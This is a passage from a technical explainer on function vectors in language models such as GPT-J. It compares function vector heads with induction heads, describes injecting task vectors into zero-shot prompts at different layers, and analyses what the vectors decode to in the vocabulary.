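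The output words are a plausible place for heads to find information about the task. By layer 8, earlier heads may have added information from "good" on the line above to the vector at "bad", so that vector could already encode that "bad" is the opposite of "good". Attention patterns alone can't confirm this.

Ordinary induction heads, which attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, would produce the same pattern. In a prompt with ten examples, the final "A:" has ten earlier occurrences, each followed by an example's output. An induction head at the last token would therefore attend to the outputs even if it carried no information about the task.

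The resemblance is only partial. GPT-J's tokenizer makes the colon a separate token, so the colon after each "Q" also matches, and an input follows it. A head that compared only single tokens would attend to inputs as well as outputs. The heads' preference for outputs suggests that they also depend on the letter before the colon, or on the word's role in the example.

### Three of the ten behave like induction heads

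To check whether these are induction heads, Todd and colleagues tested every head in GPT-J on repeated sequences of random tokens. These sequences contain no task, and they avoid the question-and-answer layout of few-shot prompts, which is itself a repeated sequence. In a sequence A, B, …, A, they measured the attention weight that each head puts on B when the model processes the second A. A head's *prefix-matching score* is the average of these weights.

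Three of the ten heads have high prefix-matching scores: 0.56 for head 12-10, 0.49 for head 8-1 and 0.31 for head 24-6. On random tokens, head 12-10 puts more than half of its attention on a single token. Other heads in the top ten also attend to the example outputs in few-shot prompts, but they don't show the induction pattern on random tokens. Several other heads in GPT-J have high prefix-matching scores but low AIEs. Todd and colleagues conclude that induction heads help form function vectors and that other heads also contribute information.

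The prefix-matching score covers only half of Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head, because it doesn't test whether the head's output makes the attended token more likely.

Copying alone is also unlikely to explain the three heads' high AIEs. The AIE is computed only on abstractive tasks, where the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A head that only copied would produce a mixture of the example outputs, and averaging over 100 prompts would turn this into a general push towards a type of word, such as plural nouns or capital cities. A shuffled-label prompt already contains ten words of that type, so this push should add little.

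### The same comparison in twelve models

Ten heads in one model are a small sample. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in twelve models: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The smallest has 70 million parameters. They rank function vector heads by the same kind of patching score as Todd and colleagues, and they rank induction heads by a score based on attention. For the attention score, they generate 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, and repeat them as $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. The score of head $h$ on this sequence is

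$$S_I(h, r) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$$

where $\alpha_h(r'_i \to r_{i+1})$ is the attention weight that the head puts on token $r_{i+1}$ when the model processes token $r'_i$. Each term measures how strongly the head attends to the token that came next the first time round. If a head spread its attention evenly, it would put only 1–2% on that token. Yin and Steinhardt average the score over 1,000 random sequences and normalise it to lie between 0 and 1.

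They then took the top 2% of heads on each score and counted the heads in both groups. Seven of the twelve models had no overlap, and the other five had an overlap of 5–15%. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, each group has about 20 heads, so a 5–15% overlap would be one to three heads.

Finding no shared head is weak evidence in the four smallest of the twelve models. They have between 48 and 144 heads in total, so each group contains at most about three heads. One shared head would give these models an overlap of a third or more, which is above the highest value that Yin and Steinhardt report, so all four must be among the seven with no overlap. The eight larger models provide better evidence, and of these, three have no overlap and five have a little.

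The two kinds of head are related, however. In most of the models, function vector heads are at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads are in the same range for function vector score. In a model with 1,024 heads, that is a rank of roughly 50 to 100, which is outside the top 2%. If the two groups were unrelated, each would be at around the 50th percentile on the other's score.

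GPT-J isn't one of the twelve models, and its overlap of three heads out of ten looks larger than theirs. But Todd and colleagues used a looser standard, counting heads with high prefix-matching scores without requiring them to be in the top 2%. Head 24-6, which scored 0.31, might not be in the top 2%.

The choice of tasks could also affect the overlap. Yin and Steinhardt scored heads on 37 of Todd and colleagues' tasks, including extractive ones, where copying from the prompt can give the right answer. This should help induction heads score well, but the overlap was still small.

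### Removing the heads

The correlation between the two scores complicates Yin and Steinhardt's removal test, which showed that models need function vector heads for few-shot prompts. They disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads in each model and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with 100 ten-example prompts for each. To account for the correlation, they spared the top 2% of function vector heads when they disabled induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way did about as little damage as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects widened as the models got larger. In the smallest model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

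The rule doesn't fully separate the two groups because it excludes only the top 2% of heads by the other group's score. When the researchers disable 20% of the heads, the function vector group therefore includes many with fairly high induction scores, and some of the damage could come from the loss of induction. The induction group likewise includes heads with moderate function vector scores, yet disabling it does little harm, which strengthens the result for induction heads.

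Other researchers have found larger effects from removing induction heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32% in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, which brought the models close to random guessing. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies found larger effects partly because they used small models, but both of these models are larger than any of the twelve that Yin and Steinhardt used.

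Their other explanation, that some induction heads also act as function vector heads, fits the evidence better. In their first experiment, which didn't use the exclusion rule, disabling induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy more than disabling random heads did. The kind of task may also matter, since pattern recognition probably relies on literal matching more than translation or antonyms do. Both results could therefore be right for the tasks each group used.

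Yin and Steinhardt attribute most of the disagreement to the two meanings of in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 500th and 50th tokens, a measure Yin and Steinhardt call the *token-loss difference*. In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads changed this measure more than disabling function vector heads did, though the gap was smaller in larger models. Disabling function vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy.

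*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three further models: a baseline, a model grown by adding layers, and a looped model that reuses its layers. In all three, disabling function vector heads damaged few-shot performance on 19 tasks more than disabling induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

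The balance between the two kinds of head differed between models, though. When the experimenters disabled a larger share of heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than it hurt the baseline on both measures. In those two kinds of model, induction heads also became more important than function vector heads for predicting tokens late in a text, which didn't happen in the baseline. A model's design can therefore affect how much it relies on each kind of head, even when function vector heads remain more important for few-shot tasks.

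### Induction with abstract patterns

If the heads are mostly different, the correlation between the two scores needs an explanation. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) offers one with *symbolic induction heads*, which continue a sequence of abstract variables instead of words. For example, "cat dog cat" and "red blue red" share no words, but both follow the pattern ABA. After "cup spoon", a head that uses this pattern could signal that the first item comes next, even though "cup spoon cup" has not appeared in the prompt.

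In that study, symbolic induction heads and standard induction heads were separate sets. The researchers also compared every head's average indirect effect (AIE) with its symbolic induction score, and concluded from this that the outputs of symbolic induction heads can be thought of as function vectors.

On this account, function vector heads attend to the example outputs because they match a word's role in the pattern, while induction heads match the word itself. This would explain why some of GPT-J's heads show the induction pattern on few-shot prompts but not on random tokens, which have no roles to match. The account is still a conjecture for tasks such as antonyms, where the head must convey how words' meanings are related as well as a position in the pattern.

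Some function vector heads begin training as induction heads. For example, head 17 in layer 8 of Pythia 6.9B had a high induction score early in training, which fell as its function vector score rose. One of two explanations Yin and Steinhardt consider is that the model first learns induction as an early version of the function vector mechanism, then replaces it with something more effective. This doesn't explain the function vector heads that never had a high induction score.

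The second explanation is that these heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. If heads mattered because they did both jobs, those with high function vector scores and low induction scores should matter less, but disabling them still did substantial damage. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

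The amount of training may also affect how clearly heads specialise. Feucht and colleagues found a similar overlap between token-level induction heads, which copy literally, and concept-level induction heads, which copy meanings. In Llama-2-7b, disabling token-level heads left accuracy on synonyms unchanged, although it was already low. In Pythia-6.9b, doing so reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two kinds may be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on about 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models they studied. GPT-J was trained on about 0.4 trillion, so its three heads with both high AIEs and high prefix-matching scores could reflect the same incomplete separation.

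## Building the vector and adding it to a prompt without examples

Once Todd and colleagues have chosen the heads, they build the vector with a single addition. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the selected heads' mean outputs:

$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}_h^t$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of function vector heads, ten of them in GPT-J, and $\bar{a}_h^t$ is the mean head output of head $h$ over the task's 100 clean prompts. A sum of averages equals the average of the sums, so the same vector is also

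$$v_t = \frac{1}{100} \sum_{i=1}^{100} \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} a_h(p_i^t)$$

The inner sum is the total that the ten heads add to the last token's residual stream on one prompt. The function vector is therefore the average of this total across prompts, and Todd and colleagues use it without rescaling it.

Adding more heads to the sum doesn't always improve the vector. Fu and colleagues varied the number of heads from 1 to 50 for visual relations and found a trade-off. With too few heads, the vector lacks part of the relation, and with too many, it includes outputs from heads that have little or no causal effect.

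The raw averages also include output that a head produces regardless of the task. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* predicts each head's expected output from its average behaviour on general text, then sums only the deviations from that prediction. Vectors built this way induced tasks about as accurately as vectors from causally selected heads, so the part of a head's output that depends on the prompt seems to be what triggers the task.

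### Adding the vector to a new prompt

*Injection* means adding the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, at one chosen layer $\ell$:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + v_t = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j \le J} a_{\ell j} + v_t$$

The vector enters the stream just as the output of one more attention head would. The model then computes the remaining layers from $h_\ell'$ as usual. Its weights, the text of the prompt and the vectors at the other tokens up to that layer stay the same. In the zero-shot antonym prompt, which has "Q: simple" on one line and "A:" on the next, the vector is added at the final colon.

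Todd and colleagues add the vector at about a third of the model's depth, which is layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J. They found that this depth works well in practice, and they use it for every task in their main comparisons instead of picking the best layer for each one.

Injection adds the vector without replacing any head's output, so the ten heads still write whatever they compute from the zero-shot prompt. The patching test that selects the heads, by contrast, replaces one head's output.

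### Why the sum can cross layers

In an ordinary few-shot run, the ten heads write to the last token at different layers. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the final state contains all ten outputs. Injection changes only the timing, because it adds the whole sum at one layer.

This shift could matter, because the layers between the injection point and a later head receive that head's output early. Todd and colleagues tested this with a variant that adds each head's mean output at that head's own layer. At every layer $k$ that contains at least one selected head, the update is

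$$h_k' = h_k + \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{A},\ \ell = k} \bar{a}_{\ell j}^t$$

A variant adds each head's average output at that head's own layer, so in GPT-J, head 8-1's average goes in at layer 8 and head 12-10's at layer 12. This worked about as well as adding the function vector at a single layer. On shuffled-label prompts, the two methods matched on all six tasks tested. On zero-shot prompts, they matched on most tasks, but the variant did worse on English–French translation and better on turning present-tense verbs into the past tense.

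Moving the heads' outputs to one layer therefore hurts performance only slightly on most tasks, even though there is little evidence that distant layers share a space. The exception is the past-tense task, which is also the one where the function vector performs worst of the six, so the move probably explains part of that result. For translation, adding the outputs earlier seems to help, perhaps because it leaves the model more layers to find the French word.

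Because the single vector is added at only one point, a researcher can move that point through the network and see where the vector stops working, which the variant doesn't allow.

### Comparison with the layer average

Todd and colleagues first tried the *layer average*, the mean of the whole residual-stream vector at one layer. When they added the average from layer 12 of GPT-J to zero-shot antonym prompts, the model gave the correct antonym 24.3% of the time. This shows that the residual stream contains information about the task.

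They then compared the two vectors at layer 9 on six tasks: antonyms, capitalising a word, capital cities, English–French translation, past tenses and plurals.

| GPT-J, average accuracy | Shuffled-label prompts | Zero-shot prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| Layer average | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| Function vector, 34 further tasks | 80.4% | 46.1% |

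On zero-shot prompts, adding the layer average barely improves accuracy, while adding the function vector raises it about tenfold. The gap is much smaller on shuffled-label prompts, which already show the layout and the kind of answer, so a vector has less to add.

Writing out the layer average suggests why it does worse:

$$\bar{h}_\ell^t = \bar{h}_0^t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\bar{m}_k^t + \sum_{j \le J} \bar{a}_{kj}^t\Big)$$

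At layer 9, this sum includes the embedding of the final colon and the average output of every MLP and head up to that point. A zero-shot prompt in the same layout also ends in a colon, so its stream already contains much of this material, and adding the average duplicates it. The sum also leaves out heads in later layers, including 12-10 and 24-6, which are among the ten that matter most. The function vector contains the average outputs of all ten heads and nothing else.

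The comparison at layer 9 could therefore put the layer average at a disadvantage, since it might work better at a later layer. On antonyms, though, Todd and colleagues plotted the effects of both vectors layer by layer and found that the function vector's were stronger.

Two other methods suggest that the shared material is a large part of the problem. Hendel and colleagues overwrite the stream instead of adding to it, so the shared material doesn't go in twice, and their vectors preserved most of the few-shot accuracy. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, subtracts the average stream on zero-shot prompts from the average on few-shot prompts, which removes what the two kinds of prompt have in common. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the difference vectors reached 73.8% on antonyms and 89.2% on past tenses.

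However, Nadaf's figures are not comparable with the 9.5% in the table. Nadaf picked the best layer and strength for each task and counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens. Every prompt also named the task with a keyword, as in "The opposite of X is", so the model needed less information from the vector.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The percentages in the table are *top-1 accuracy*, the share of prompts for which the model's most probable next token is the expected one. If the expected answer has several tokens, Todd and colleagues check only the first, so "Pret" counts as correct when the answer is "Pretoria".

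They also test only queries that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples. Few-shot accuracy on these queries is therefore 100%, so they suggest reading the results as the proportion of the model's task performance that the vector carries. On that reading, GPT-J's vectors carry a little over half of its performance on the six tasks, and fail on about four in ten queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples.

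Accuracy varies widely between tasks. In a separate experiment on the same six tasks, GPT-J's zero-shot accuracy with the vector was 83.2% for capital cities, 70.5% for capitalising, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for French and 19.7% for past tenses. These average about 52%, slightly below the 57.5% average in the main comparison.

The 34 further tasks include many extractive ones, such as picking the first item from a list. Todd and colleagues don't report this group's average accuracy without the vector, so the gain is harder to judge. Picking at random from a list of three would already give the right answer a third of the time.

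Filtering could make the vectors look better than they are, so Todd and colleagues repeated the GPT-J test without it. The results were very similar, with slight drops on a few tasks. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Hitomi Yanaka and Taisei Yamamoto found that GPT-J with ten examples answers 64.5% of antonym queries correctly. If the vector worked only on those queries, its unfiltered accuracy would fall from 48.2% to about 31%. Because any drop was slight, the vector must also correctly answer many queries that GPT-J missed with examples. GPT-J may miss a query after one set of examples and get it right after another.

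Top-1 accuracy can also miss cases where a vector moves the model towards the right answer. When Todd and colleagues injected the French vector after "wolf", GPT-J gave a wrong answer, but the log-probability of "lou", the start of "loup", still rose by 6.3. For "advertisement", the dataset's answer is "publicité", and the vector also promoted the start of "annonce", another valid translation that is scored as wrong.

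### Which layers respond to the vector

Todd and colleagues added the vector at different layers and found that zero-shot accuracy was highest when they added it at early and middle layers and fell to near zero at late ones. In GPT-J, the drop comes about two thirds of the way through the network. The larger models they tested show the same pattern, with the sharpest drop in the largest model. On extractive tasks, GPT-J's accuracy varies less with the layer, though on many of these tasks it also peaks in the middle layers.

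Other researchers have found similar profiles with different vectors:

- *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), which builds a vector from a single few-shot prompt, reports that accuracy is stable in early layers, peaks about a third of the way through and then drops sharply.
- Hendel and colleagues, who chose the layer on a separate development set, found a peak at a similar intermediate layer in LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, despite their different depths.
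- Fu and colleagues found the best results for visual relations at around layer 19, with weaker effects both earlier and later. They attribute the weak early effect to a lack of semantic abstraction in those layers.

The best layer for injecting a task isn't necessarily the layer where the task is easiest to detect. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) measured how well one can decode the task from the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. Decodability peaked at layer 15 for naming parts of speech and at layer 13 for bitwise arithmetic, both somewhat deeper than a third of the way through the model. A gap between the best layers for injection and detection would make sense if the model needs several layers after the injection to use the task, but the evidence comes from different models and tasks.

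### Does the vector trigger a computation or write the answer?

Todd and colleagues infer from the layer profile that the vector triggers computation in later layers. Suppose instead that the vector wrote the answer directly, and that later components ignored it. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the final state would be

$$h_L' = h_L + v_t$$

whichever layer received the vector. Injection at layer 25 would then work as well as injection at layer 9. In fact it hardly works at all, so the early effect must depend on how later attention heads and MLPs respond to the vector.

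The model also normalises its final state, but this happens after the last layer and would affect early and late injections alike.

This argument rules out a vector that works entirely by itself, but it doesn't identify the later computation, and the drop at late layers could have other causes.

**The vector's size probably doesn't fully explain why adding it late in the network works less well.** The residual stream may grow as layers add to it, so a vector of fixed size could become a small fraction of the total. But when Nadaf extracted a new vector at each layer, injected it at the same layer and tried strengths from half to five times its natural size, early injection still worked best. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the best layer averaged 11.0 for antonyms and 6.5 for capital cities.

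By the late layers, the model could have already settled on another answer. Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that adding a vector there can't correct what earlier layers have computed, while replacing the whole state can. They compared function vectors with Hendel-style task vectors, which overwrite the residual stream, and found that the task vectors tended to be more effective in later layers.

This would mean that a late function vector fails partly because it competes with an existing prediction. But the comparison is hard to interpret because Yanaka and Yamamoto don't specify which query ended the few-shot prompts that supplied the replacement states. If it was the test query, a late state could already contain the answer. Hendel and colleagues used a dummy query to avoid this. Competition is also compatible with the function vector acting as a trigger, since a trigger has to arrive before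 the model finishes processing the query.

**The vector could work by boosting a fixed set of words.** For example, making all capital cities more likely might be enough if the model already associates Syria with Damascus. Todd and colleagues respond with tasks that run in cycles, such as antonyms. The antonym vector works in both directions, from "big" to "small" and back. If it did this by being added to a word's embedding, adding it twice would change nothing, so $v$ would have to be zero.

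The model doesn't have to land exactly on a word's embedding, however. It only has to rank the right word highest, so a looser version of the argument is more appropriate. Let $s_q(w)$ be the logit of word $w$ after query $q$ without the vector, and let $c(w)$ be a fixed boost. To get both opposites right, the boost must satisfy

$$s_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) + c(\text{small}) > s_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + c(\text{big})$$

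$$s_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) + c(\text{big}) > s_{\text{small}}(\text{small}) + c(\text{small})$$

When one adds the two lines, the boosts cancel:

$$s_{\text{big}}(\text{small}) + s_{\text{small}}(\text{big}) > s_{\text{big}}(\text{big}) + s_{\text{small}}(\text{small})$$

A fixed boost can therefore work in both directions only if the unmodified model, over the two prompts combined, already prefers giving the opposite to repeating the query. A model that tends to repeat the query does not meet this condition.

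GPT-J tends to repeat the query in some cyclic tasks. Without a vector, it answers "Sunday" with "Sunday", "December" with "December" and "z" with "z". With the vector for the next item, it answers "Monday", "January" and "a". With the vector for the previous item, it answers "Saturday", "November" and "y".

Todd and colleagues also measured which words gain the most from the capital-city vector, and the results are more direct evidence against a fixed boost. After "South Africa", the log-probability of "Pret" rose by 4.7 and that of "London" by 1.3. After "Syria", "Damascus" rose by 4.9 and "London" by 2.2.

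If the vector added a fixed amount to each word's logit, the difference between the gains of "Pret" and "London" would be the same for every query. The difference is 3.4 for South Africa but at most 1.6 for Syria, because "Pret" is not among the five words that gained most for Syria, and the fifth of these gained 3.8. These two queries show that the effect of the same vector depends on the country in the prompt, so something after layer 9 must combine the vector with the country.

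The layer where the answer becomes readable also fits the trigger account. Nadaf applied the model's output layer to intermediate states of prompts with no examples and no added vector, to find where the right answer first entered the ten highest-ranked tokens. This typically happened between layers 22 and 36, in models with 32 or 42 layers. For past tenses in the instruction-tuned Llama, the best layer for adding the vector averaged 13.8, and the answer first became readable at layer 24. For capital cities, these layers were 5.2 and 30.

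Part of this gap may come from how Nadaf measured success. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, but the readability test looked only for the answer's first token as the next token. The readability test also used unsteered runs, so it shows when the model normally produces an answer, not when the vector causes one.

Nadaf then examined the states after injection and found that model families differed. In Llama and Gemma, on tasks where the answer had not been readable, it remained almost unreadable in the intermediate layers even when injection succeeded. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, the share of readable answers rose from 1.2% to 91.8% on the task of naming an object's colour. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Mistral write information about the answer directly, while vectors in Llama and Gemma change how later components work.

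The colour result is weak evidence that the vector writes the answer directly. There are few common colours, so a vector that promoted all of them would put the right one in the top ten most of the time. Nadaf's controls show that a classifier that ignores the object can also achieve this. A similar jump on antonyms is harder to explain that way because the possible answers are far more varied, but it could also arise if the vector triggered a computation whose result became readable sooner.

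Todd and colleagues cite Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that language models solve some one-to-one relations directly, by adding a vector in late layers. Those vectors work best there and have little or no effect in early layers, while the effect of function vectors peaks early. This contrast suggests that function vectors work through a different mechanism, though a model could use both on the same task.

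### Tasks where the vector does little

The four abstractive tasks on which GPT-J's vectors had little effect (lowercasing, athletes' sports, synonyms and film-review sentiment) all passed the majority-label test. The accuracy figures include only queries that GPT-J could answer when given examples, so inability to do the tasks doesn't explain the failures.

The vectors for two of these tasks do contain the right range of answers. When Todd and colleagues decoded them into words, the sport vector gave "basketball" and "football", and the sentiment vector gave "positive" and "negative". But the model still has to choose among those answers. For sentiment, the choice depends on a whole sentence, and the representation at the last token of a zero-shot prompt may not include enough information about that sentence.

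Lowercasing is harder to explain, since the vector for the reverse task, capitalising, works well. The ten heads with the highest average scores may not be the right ones for lowercasing, or the vector may contain the information but be too weak at its natural size. Todd and colleagues moved the injection point through GPT-J's layers, and the lowercasing vector still had little effect, so the choice of layer doesn't seem to be the cause.

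Some of these failures may be specific to GPT-J. In Nadaf's study, synonym vectors reached 35.7% in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, about half the figure for antonyms. Vectors for naming a word's category reached 8.5% in the same model and 90.2% in the base version of Gemma-2-9B. Across six models, the better a model did on a task without a vector, the better the vector worked, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. This fits the view that a vector redirects an ability the model already has.

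### Negation

Most of the tasks above map one word to another. Yanaka and Yamamoto tested function vectors on sentences, using product and service reviews that contain "not", "no" or "n't". One task was to extract the negation word itself. The other was to identify its *scope*, the part of the sentence that it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". They used GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, a newer model with four billion parameters, and asked for the scope in several formats:

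| Accuracy with ten examples | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract the negation word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Copy out the scope | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Put brackets round the scope | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
| Give the last word of the scope | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

The simple rule for identifying the negation word is to always answer "not". For copying or bracketing the scope, the rule selects everything from the negation word onwards, and for giving the last word of the scope, it selects the last word of the sentence. Yanaka and Yamamoto left a fourth scope format, which labels each token 0 or 1, out of the vector tests because both models scored 0% on it.

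For the negation word, vectors reached about 90% zero-shot accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, again counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples. Yanaka and Yamamoto conclude that the models form a faithful vector for this task, as they do for antonyms, but that conclusion is too strong. With ten examples, neither model did better than always answering "not", so "not" is probably the right answer to most of the counted queries. A vector that merely made "not" more likely would score well on them.

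For scope, accuracy with the vectors ranged from 0% to 50%. In GPT-J the function vector had a slight effect when the model had to copy out the scope or give its last word. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that extracting several tokens may be a hard task to recognise, or that the models may not grasp scope from the examples. The one-word format was also difficult, which suggests that the length of the answer isn't the only obstacle. Qwen3-4B beat the simple rule by 14 to 20 points on copying and bracketing, so at least that model learns something about scope from the examples that the function vector doesn't reproduce.

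The method may contribute to the failure. Yanaka and Yamamoto scored heads by patching zero-shot prompts rather than shuffled-label prompts, so heads that supply only the layout or the type of answer could rank highly. They also added the same vector at every generated token. In a bracketing task, the model has to copy words, open a bracket at the right place, continue copying and then close it. One fixed vector may not work well here, because each step depends on what the model has already written.

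## What the vector decodes to in the vocabulary

A function vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so researchers can feed it to the model's output layer, which turns the final state into next-token probabilities. Todd and colleagues did this to see which words each vector favours. The capital-city vector favours capitals, but the French vector favours nonsense and still works, so it can't work simply by promoting possible answers.

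### From a vector to a list of words

This technique is *vocabulary decoding*, also known as the *logit lens*, a name that comes from a 2020 blog post by a writer called nostalgebraist. It has four steps:

1. Normalise the vector in the same way that the model normalises its final state. GPT-J subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift.
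2. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix, which has one row for each of about 50,000 tokens. This gives a logit for every token.
3. Convert the logits into probabilities.
4. Sort the tokens by probability and read the top of the list.

In symbols, with $W_U$ for the output matrix and $b$ for a fixed bias that some models add, the decoded distribution is

$$D(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(v) + b\big)$$

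Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and a vector decoded to logits of 3 for "Paris", 1 for "received" and 0 for "cards". The probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%.

Step 1 discards the vector's length, so a vector and a copy twice as long decode to the same list. Injecting them would have different effects, however, so decoding can't show whether a vector is strong enough to change an answer.

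The output layer also decodes vectors from the middle of the network poorly. It is trained on final states, and earlier layers may store the same information in directions that have little effect on its output until later layers convert them. Nadaf notes that the logit lens is known to fail at early layers for this reason. A function vector is hard to decode this way because it sums outputs from heads in several layers and is added to GPT-J's residual stream with about two thirds of the network still to come. Nonsense tokens could mean that the vector contains no information about the answers, or that it contains information the output layer can't decode. Sensible tokens show only what the vector would add to the prediction if no later layer responded to it.

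### The decoded tokens for each task

Todd and colleagues list the five most probable tokens for each vector they extracted from GPT-J. The table shows ten of these lists alongside the effect of injecting each vector into zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Five highest tokens | Zero-shot accuracy with the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Capital city | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% |
| Capitalise a word | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% |
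| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% |
| English–French | "masc", "embr" and three symbols or stray bytes | 44.7% |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% |
| Athlete's sport | basketball, football, soccer, baseball, tennis | little effect |
| Film-review sentiment | positive and negative (each with and without a leading space), neutral | little effect |
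| Lowercase the first letter | dr, nr, lc, mc, mr | little effect |
| Synonym | edible, adjective, noun, slang, caster | little effect |

Most function vectors decode to lists that contain words of the type the task requires. The vector for naming a product's maker gives Microsoft, Motorola, Samsung, Disney and IBM, and the one for naming the state of an American national park gives four states and the Netherlands. The currency vector gives "Japanese", "Chinese", "Arabic", "Russian" and "American", which are not currencies but could be the first words of answers such as "Japanese yen".

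The antonym list is different because its words describe opposition instead of being likely answers. Almost any adjective, noun or verb can be an antonym, so the answers don't form a narrow class that five tokens could represent. The synonym list similarly includes "adjective", "noun" and "slang", which are labels used in dictionaries.

The translation lists are mostly unreadable. One reason may be that GPT-J splits many French words into pieces, as it does with "loup", so its vocabulary has few whole French words. Even the "è" in the French list is probably not a French letter, because GPT-J's tokenizer writes each raw byte as a single character, and "è" stands for one byte of a multi-byte character.

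The lists also don't distinguish some tasks from each other. The French and Spanish lists share four of their five tokens, and the German list shares three with each of them. The lists for naming a landmark's country and a park's country have four countries in common. The overlap between the two country tasks is expected, since a list of possible outputs doesn't determine which output belongs to which input. The antonym and synonym tasks, for example, both output English words but require opposite choices.

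### Readable tokens and working vectors

The French vector shows that a vector can work without readable top tokens. It reaches 44.7% accuracy, far more than GPT-J does without a vector.

A vector can decode to readable tokens and still not work. The sentiment vector decodes to the two permitted answers, with "neutral" in fifth place, but it hardly changes the model's accuracy. The sport and lowercasing vectors fail in the same way.

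The six main tasks fall between these extremes, and they don't show a relationship between clean decoding and accuracy either. The past-tense and plural lists are equally clean, but the plural vector is more than twice as accurate as the past-tense one. The capitalising vector decodes to an odd mixture of "Vanilla", "Copy" and "Adapter", which share only a capital letter, yet it is the second most effective of the six.

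Five tokens are a very small part of the distribution, however. Useful information could be spread thinly over thousands of lower-ranked tokens.

### Rebuilding a vector from its vocabulary

Todd and colleagues tested whether the decoded words are enough to recreate a working vector. They took the distribution $D(v_t)$ for a task, kept its top $k$ tokens and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1. Call the result $Q_{tk}$. They then searched for a new vector that decodes to the same distribution:

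$$\hat{v}_{tk} = \arg\min_v \; \mathrm{CE}\big(Q_{tk},\, D(v)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two distributions match. The search uses only the original vector's decoded probabilities, not the vector itself. Todd and colleagues ran the search once with the top 100 tokens and once with all 50,000 or so, then injected each new vector into zero-shot prompts.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
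|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise a word | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English–French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Four of the six vectors rebuilt to match 100 tokens do about as well as no vector, even though the matches were nearly perfect. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical, was at most 0.0052. So a vector that favours the same hundred tokens as the antonym vector, in nearly the same proportions, doesn't produce antonyms. Todd and colleagues conclude that the function vector contains some needed information beyond its top decoded tokens, and these results support that.

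The results for vectors rebuilt from the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret. These vectors average 32.7% over the six tasks, compared with 52.2% for the originals, and Todd and colleagues treat the shortfall as further evidence that function vectors encode more than which words to boost. But a distribution over all tokens contains almost everything about the vector, because GPT-J's states have 4,096 entries and 50,000 logits are normally more than enough to solve for them. If the match were exact, the search would have to return the original vector, apart from its length and a constant added to every entry, which the normalisation removes.

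The rebuilt vectors could therefore do worse even if the distribution is missing no information, for two reasons. First, the match isn't exact, with KL divergences between 0.0019 and 0.0145. Cross-entropy also weights each token by its probability, so errors on tens of thousands of improbable tokens add almost nothing to the loss, and the search does little to correct them. Second, decoding doesn't constrain the rebuilt vector's length, so unless the vector is rescaled, its length depends on where the search starts and how long it runs. A vector with the right direction and the wrong length could easily fail when injected.

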